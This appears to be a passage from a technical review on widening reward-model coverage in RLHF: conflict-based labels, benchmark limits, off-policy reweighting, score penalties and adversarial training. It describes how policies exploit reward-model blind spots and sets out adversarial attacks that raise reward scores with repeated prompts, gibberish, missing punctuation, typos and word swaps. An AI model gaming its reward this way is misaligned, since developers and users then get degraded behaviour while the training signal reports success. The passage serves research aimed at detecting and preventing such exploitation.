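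One experiment compared conflict-based labels with the same number of labels on randomly chosen responses, using each set to refine a reward model and then train a policy. The conflict-based labels produced a better policy in all 12 comparisons, which covered two tasks, three thresholds and two automated labellers. On the helpfulness task at the highest threshold, the policy's average score from a stronger reward model was −2.3 with no new labels, 1.0 with random labels and 3.4 with conflict-based labels.

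The experiments suited the method. For the safety task, the researchers trained the policy and the reward model on different categories of harm, with only one in common, so many of their blind spots differed. The method treats agreement between the two models as safe, on the assumption that a strong policy's existing behaviour is trustworthy. If the policy often gives a fluent wrong answer and the reward model also scores it highly, the conflict score is low and nobody checks the answer. The conflict score also uses the probability of the whole response, which generally falls with length. Some apparent conflicts may therefore arise only because the reward model gives higher scores to longer answers than the policy usually produces.

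### What benchmark accuracy can show

Public benchmarks are the easiest check to run because their labels already exist. They also cover a wider range of responses than most developers' own test sets. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), for example, contains 1,865 prompts with answers from 20 models and some human writers.

Those answers may still differ from what a policy produces as it learns to raise its score. In two of the benchmark's six areas, wrong answers came from a model instructed to go off topic or make mistakes. A deliberate mistake may be easier to spot than one that remains after thousands of training steps because the reward model scored it highly.

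Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores closely tracked how well reward models picked the best of several responses. The scores were less reliable for reinforcement learning, because performance could drop sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model families. Malik and colleagues recommend using the same family for both. Following that advice may make errors harder to detect, since related models are more likely to make the same errors, and conflict scores cannot detect errors that both models share.

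Accuracy can also mislead because it ignores how far apart a reward model's scores are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy is likely to produce, even if it ranks them perfectly. Dividing every score by 100 leaves accuracy unchanged but divides the variance by 10,000, which raises their lower bound on training time about 22-fold. A reward model can also separate one policy's responses well and another's poorly, so a single benchmark score cannot describe both cases.

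Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, compared reward models' benchmark scores with the judgement of real users. They used each of nine reward models to select training pairs from the same 128,000 responses, then trained a copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each set. Users then cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which. Four of the nine copies were rated no higher than the original Llama model.

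The researchers' own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, reached a correlation of .77 with the users' ratings. Pairwise accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor. Across categories such as maths and coding, a reward model's scores near its lowest predicted the ratings better than its average did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak, which supports reporting results by group. But the correlation is based on only nine reward models, so its 95% interval runs from about .2 to .95, even before allowing for the choice of the best predictor among many. The policies were also trained on a fixed set of the original model's responses, so they had little opportunity to find new weaknesses.

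The original RewardBench did worse, with a negative correlation between its scores and the users' ratings. Range restriction may explain part of this, because Frick and colleagues picked reward models that already scored well on RewardBench. Such selection would weaken a positive correlation but would not normally reverse it, although with nine models chance could make the weakened correlation negative.

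Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, measured accuracy outside the training data more directly. They trained reward models on one set of preferences and tested them on other sets of the same general kind. They mainly studied large models that learn from a smaller model's labels, but also trained reward models on the original labels. The table shows the accuracy of those based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

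| Test data | Trained on HelpSteer3 | Trained on Anthropic Helpful | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 67.8% | 71.3% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 61.0% | 72.6% | 64.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.5% | 71.5% | 77.3% |

The reward model trained on HelpSteer3 lost 18 points when it was tested on Anthropic Helpful, the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues collected. The table shows that even a reward model trained on Anthropic Helpful reached only 72.6% there, so about 7 points of the drop probably come from harder or noisier comparisons and about 12 from training on different data. Across all the helpfulness and harmlessness datasets and both model families in the study, the loss from training on different data averaged 5.2 points. A developer could use the same comparison in an audit by fitting a second reward model to labels from the weak group and measuring how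 much better it does there than the first.

Some of the lost accuracy may not be error, because different labellers may have wanted different things. Le and colleagues point out that the datasets differ in prompts, style and labelling rules as well as in responses. Preferred responses average 389 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 but 56 in Anthropic Helpful. A reward model trained on Anthropic Helpful and tested on HelpSteer3 lost 11.6 points, almost the same as in the other direction. If HelpSteer3 contains stronger responses, as its later date suggests, moving from strong responses to weak ones reduced accuracy no more than moving from weak to strong.

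## How can queries and training be changed to cover more?

When an audit finds a kind of response that a reward model scores inaccurately, the most direct remedy is to collect comparisons that include it. Before any audit, a developer can also reserve a fixed share of queries for behaviour the current policy would rarely produce. Other remedies change how the developer fits the reward model, and they mostly require more computation instead of more labels.

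### A reserved share of queries

Responses for the reserved comparisons can come from the same sources as those for an audit, such as early checkpoints and weaker models, or from a strong model told to answer badly. Some of these comparisons must also pair poor responses with excellent ones to measure the gap between them.

In the earlier example of correctness and style, every queried answer was correct, so the labels contained no evidence about the weight on correctness, whose true value was 3. A single comparison between a correct answer and an equally stylish wrong one provides some evidence, because labellers would choose the correct answer 95% of the time if the weight were 3, 50% if it were 0 and 27% if it were −1.

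A single label is weak evidence, and about one in 20 is misleading. The table shows the weight a developer would fit after various outcomes, with a mild penalty on large weights (an eighth of the squared weight, added to the summed loss). The last column gives the predicted chance that labellers prefer the correct, plain answer to the wrong, stylish one, and the true chance is 91%.

| Linking comparisons | Won by the correct answer | Fitted weight | Correct and plain over wrong and stylish |
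|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.04 | 58% |
| 1 | 0 | −1.04 | 15% |
| 3 | 3 | 1.76 | 74% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.51 | 45% |
| 10 | 10 | 2.65 | 88% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.78 | 75% |

One mistake is enough to leave the wrong answer ahead when there are three labels, but not when there are ten. Smaller faults require more labels. If correctness were worth only 1 point, labellers would choose the correct answer 73% of the time, and a developer would need 11 labels for a 95% chance that the majority was right.

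Comparisons that one response nearly always wins reveal little about the size of the gap. Suppose the worst responses are 6 points below the best, so that the best win 99.8% of the time. Adding two intermediate levels, so that each comparison spans only 2 points, measures the total gap equally well with about a fifth as many labels. The reserve should therefore include mediocre responses as well as terrible ones.

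These figures are calculations, not experimental results, and they assume the Bradley-Terry model and one missing feature. The strong-weak pairs in *ActiveUltraFeedback* did better than pairs of strong answers, but the DeltaQwen results suggest that a reward model can learn to recognise the stronger model's habits when that model always supplies the preferred answer.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes the training of a family of reasoning models, reports adding preference pairs in which the stronger language model wrote the bad response and the weaker one wrote the good response. One way to get the bad response was to give the stronger model a slightly off-topic version of the prompt. Without such methods, the paper explains, the two responses in a pair would be too easy to tell apart.

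Training data also needs varied examples of poor responses. *RoboReward* (2026) tested this with reward models that score robot videos. One version learned from real failures on a single robot platform and successful demonstrations from many others. The failures weren't varied enough for good accuracy across the whole benchmark. *RoboReward* added variety by cutting successful videos short and by changing instructions so that they no longer matched the videos. These artificial failures take almost no effort to label but may not resemble real ones.

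### Hypothetical behaviour

A developer can also ask about behaviour that no policy has produced. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) tested an early version of this idea in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. Their method, ReQueST, first learns how an environment responds to actions from random behaviour. It then constructs four kinds of hypothetical behaviour: some with high predicted reward, some with low predicted reward, some on which several reward models disagree, and some unlike anything already labelled. A simulated user labelled each step as good, neutral or unsafe, so the labels were ratings instead of comparisons.

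In one task, a point had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap during training and close to it during testing. Reward models fitted to behaviour from the training environment never learned about the trap, and agents using them fell into it 75% of the time. A reward model trained with hypothetical queries detected every unsafe state, and the agent using it never entered one.

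The high-reward queries also revealed an error before any agent could exploit it. The goal was up and to the right of the starting point, and an early reward model extrapolated that positions even further in that direction were better. ReQueST's queries included those positions, and the simulated user labelled them neutral.

ReQueST also beat the methods that queried only real behaviour in the video game Car Racing, even though the cars started the same way in training and testing. Leaving out the low-reward queries reduced performance the most in that game, because cars rarely left the road in the ordinary training data. In the navigation task, leaving out the low-reward queries made no difference, but leaving out the disagreement queries reduced performance. In a third task, recognising handwritten digits, novelty queries helped at first but later wasted labels on near-duplicates.

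Hypothetical queries gave wider coverage, but they did no better than ordinary ones, and sometimes worse, when Reddy and colleagues tested the navigation and digit models under the same conditions as in training. They had also designed the navigation task so that unrealistic queries would help, and each result is based on three runs.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) repeated the approach with real people in a three-dimensional simulation. Training involved about a tenth as many instances of unsafe behaviour as reinforcement learning typically requires. Both projects needed an environment model good enough to generate behaviour that a labeller could judge. Chat developers have an easier job because a language model can write a hypothetical bad answer directly.

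### Reweighting old comparisons

Off-policy corrected reward modelling, which Ackermann and colleagues propose, needs no new labels. It gives more weight to old comparisons whose responses have become more likely under the current policy. For a pair of responses A and B, the importance weight is

weight = [new(A) × new(B)] / [old(A) × old(B)]

where old and new are a response's probabilities under the policy that supplied the comparisons and under the current policy. If both responses have become twice as likely, the pair counts four times as much. The developer trains the policy on 100,000 samples, calculates the weights, fits a new reward model to the same comparisons and continues training. Each new stage also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one.

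The method improved results in every main comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning. For a one-billion-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts, it raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6% on the same task and from 66.1% to 69.5% on a chat task. A larger reward model both labelled the comparisons and judged these results. When GPT-4.1 nano was used for both labelling and judging, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The method increased the smaller model's training time from 549 to 653 minutes.

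The weights themselves may account for little of the improvement. In a single-run comparison, ordinary training reached a win rate of 59.6%, changing only the reference for the KL penalty reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. To avoid extreme weights, Ackermann and colleagues raised each one to the power of 0.001, which turns a ratio of 10²⁰ into about 1.05, so all the comparisons count almost equally. Powers between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates of 70% to 74%, with no clear trend. Refitting may have helped partly because each new reward model made different random errors, so the policy could no longer exploit the old ones.

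Better evidence for reweighting comes from a toy problem in which a policy chose a point on a plane. The reward model was a network with four hidden units, too small to fit the true reward everywhere. With the raw weights, each refit made the reward model accurate near the current policy, and after three rounds the policy was close to optimal.

Raw weights work badly for language models because a few comparisons can swamp the rest. The effective sample size measures this:

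effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

It is roughly the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give the same precision.

| Weights of four comparisons | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4.0 |
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 2.9 |
| 10, 1, 1, 1 | 1.6 |
| 100, 1, 1, 1 | 1.1 |

In the earlier example with three kinds of response, one round of training made the overrated kind about 60 times as common. If a developer reweighted 10,000 comparisons from the original policy to match the trained policy, their effective sample size would be about 7.5. Flattening the weights avoids this reduction but removes most of the correction.

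Reweighting also cannot supply missing responses. Language models give every response some probability, so the weights are always defined, but a one-in-a-million response has only a 2% chance of appearing in 10,000 comparisons. If every queried answer is correct, reweighting cannot show how much correctness matters. The developer also needs the old policy's probabilities, which public preference datasets often lack.

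### Penalties on the scores

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, change the fitting loss instead. Their method, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty whenever the average score in a batch (the comparisons processed in one training step) moves away from zero:

total loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ × (average score in the batch)²

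Training can always lower the Bradley-Terry loss slightly by widening score gaps that already have the right sign. Hong and colleagues found that this makes the network's internal representations vary more and more in size, and that the penalty reduced this variation. They argue that the variation produces overconfident scores on unfamiliar responses.

The reward models were tested on both familiar and new prompts, with responses from either the 17 language models used in training or four others. The penalty improved accuracy in all four combinations. An eight-billion-parameter reward model with the penalty also gained more than 5% on the complex tasks in RM-Bench. In a test of the resulting policies, answers became 40% shorter and the win rate rose by 7%.

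*BaseReward* (2025), which presents a reward model for text and images, found less use for such penalties. It tested a similar one at several strengths and left it out of its standard recipe.

A penalty on scores contains no information about what labellers want. In the correctness example, suppose the reward model has only its two weights and every answer in the batch is correct. Average style is 0.5, so the penalty pushes the weight on correctness to −0.5. The model then predicts a 23% chance that labellers prefer the correct, plain answer to the wrong, stylish one. A real network can shift its average score in many other ways and might not make this mistake, but the penalty doesn't prevent it.

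*reWordBench* (2025) reports a similar limit for a training penalty that pushes a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. The penalty made accuracy more stable when test responses were reworded or otherwise altered, and a language-model judge preferred outputs chosen using the resulting reward model. The benefit did not extend to safety questions, presumably because the training data contained none.

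### Training on adversarial responses

Adversarial training searches for bad responses that score highly and adds them to the training data. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to find responses that one reward model scored above average and a second scored very low. When the policy targeted three leading reward models, human judges agreed that its response was worse than an ordinary one in 100%, 83% and 79% of pairs. One reward model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

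The researchers then added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data for their own reward models. They assumed that the ordinary response was better, without asking labellers. After two rounds, the same search no longer found successful attacks. Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as usual, although the best quality they reached rose only slightly.

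Bukharin and colleagues also tested a method that needs less computation, which takes random responses to other prompts and treats them as poor answers to the current prompt. This resembles keeping a set of deliberately bad behaviour with assumed labels. The method performed well, but training stayed stable for longer with the adversarial pairs.

The search tripled the computation, from 224 to 672 GPU hours. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the pairs resembled one another. Like an ensemble, the search relies on disagreement, so it misses responses that both reward models overrate. The assumed labels may also be wrong, since people did not confirm about a fifth of the attacks on two of the three leading models. Having people label 1,000 pairs would remove much of that risk at a modest cost.

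A reward model that resists one kind of attack may still fail against another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) trained three-billion-parameter reward models against several kinds of manipulation and tested each model on the other kinds. In the first three columns below, the attacker could make up to 512 edits to a rejected answer and succeeded if the edited answer outscored the preferred one. In the last column, the attacker inserted an irrelevant sentence into a good answer and succeeded if the score rose.

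| Training | Typos and word shuffling | Swaps guided by the model's gradients | Plausible word swaps | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93% | 95% | 99% | 2.3% |
| Against typos and shuffling | 67% | 88% | 96% | 1.8% |
| Against gradient-guided swaps | 74% | 68% | 97% | 2.0% |
| Against inserted sentences | 85% | 92% | 98% | 0.03% |
| Combined | 63% | 65% | 97% | 0.03% |

Training against typos or swaps barely helped against inserted sentences. The combined method gave the broadest protection. Plausible word swaps still nearly always succeeded against it, but they took 83 edits on average instead of 49. Average accuracy on ordinary benchmarks hardly changed.

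The more robust reward model improved policies slightly. In experiments with an eight-billion-parameter model, a language-model judge preferred the policy trained on the more robust reward model in about 46% of comparisons and the other policy in 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. The gain was statistically significant and came with less drift from the original policy.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Using labels on poor behaviour leaves fewer for the frontier, but moving a small share of them reduces accuracy at the frontier only slightly, because errors in a fitted weight shrink roughly with the square root of the number of labels. If a developer with 10,000 comparisons reserves 10% of them for poor behaviour, errors at the frontier grow by about 5%. In the correctness example, if half of the reserved pairs compare a correct answer with a wrong one, the developer can estimate the weight on correctness,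 which was completely unknown before, with a typical error of about 0.2. Reserving half of all the comparisons would reduce that error only to about 0.09, while errors at the frontier could grow by 41%.

Experiments suggest that widening coverage can hurt performance more when labels are scarce. In Hu and colleagues' robot tasks, drawing even 20% of the queries from old behaviour lowered performance. In *Chasing the Tail*, policies won 22.4% of comparisons when the reward model learned only from strong outside answers, against 26.8% when it learned only from the policy's own. Combining the two datasets raised the win rate to 30.7% but did not improve scores on HealthBench, a medical test with more objective criteria. The researchers suspect that the extra responses taught the reward model superficial features that a language-model judge favours. Because the outside answers were all excellent,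 the experiment shows the effect of leaving the policy's own range but doesn't test whether adding poor answers would help.

A developer who trains a single policy, collects new labels in every round and then discards the reward model therefore has little reason to set aside more than a small reserve. Active exploration may offset the labels the reserve uses, since it can save far more.

Wider coverage is worth the extra labels when the developer plans to freeze the reward model and train new policies from scratch, or to release it for other people to use, because new labels may not be available to correct its errors. The same is true if the reward model will filter training data or screen the output of many different models, since it will have to score poor responses from the start. If it will pick the best of thousands of samples, the developer should use some of the labels reserved for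 wider coverage on responses found by searching for high scores, because random poor answers will rarely include the ones it scores highest. Where a single unsafe action could injure someone, it is not acceptable to wait for the policy to reveal an error, so the developer has to collect labels on dangerous behaviour beforehand, from simulations or hypothetical examples.
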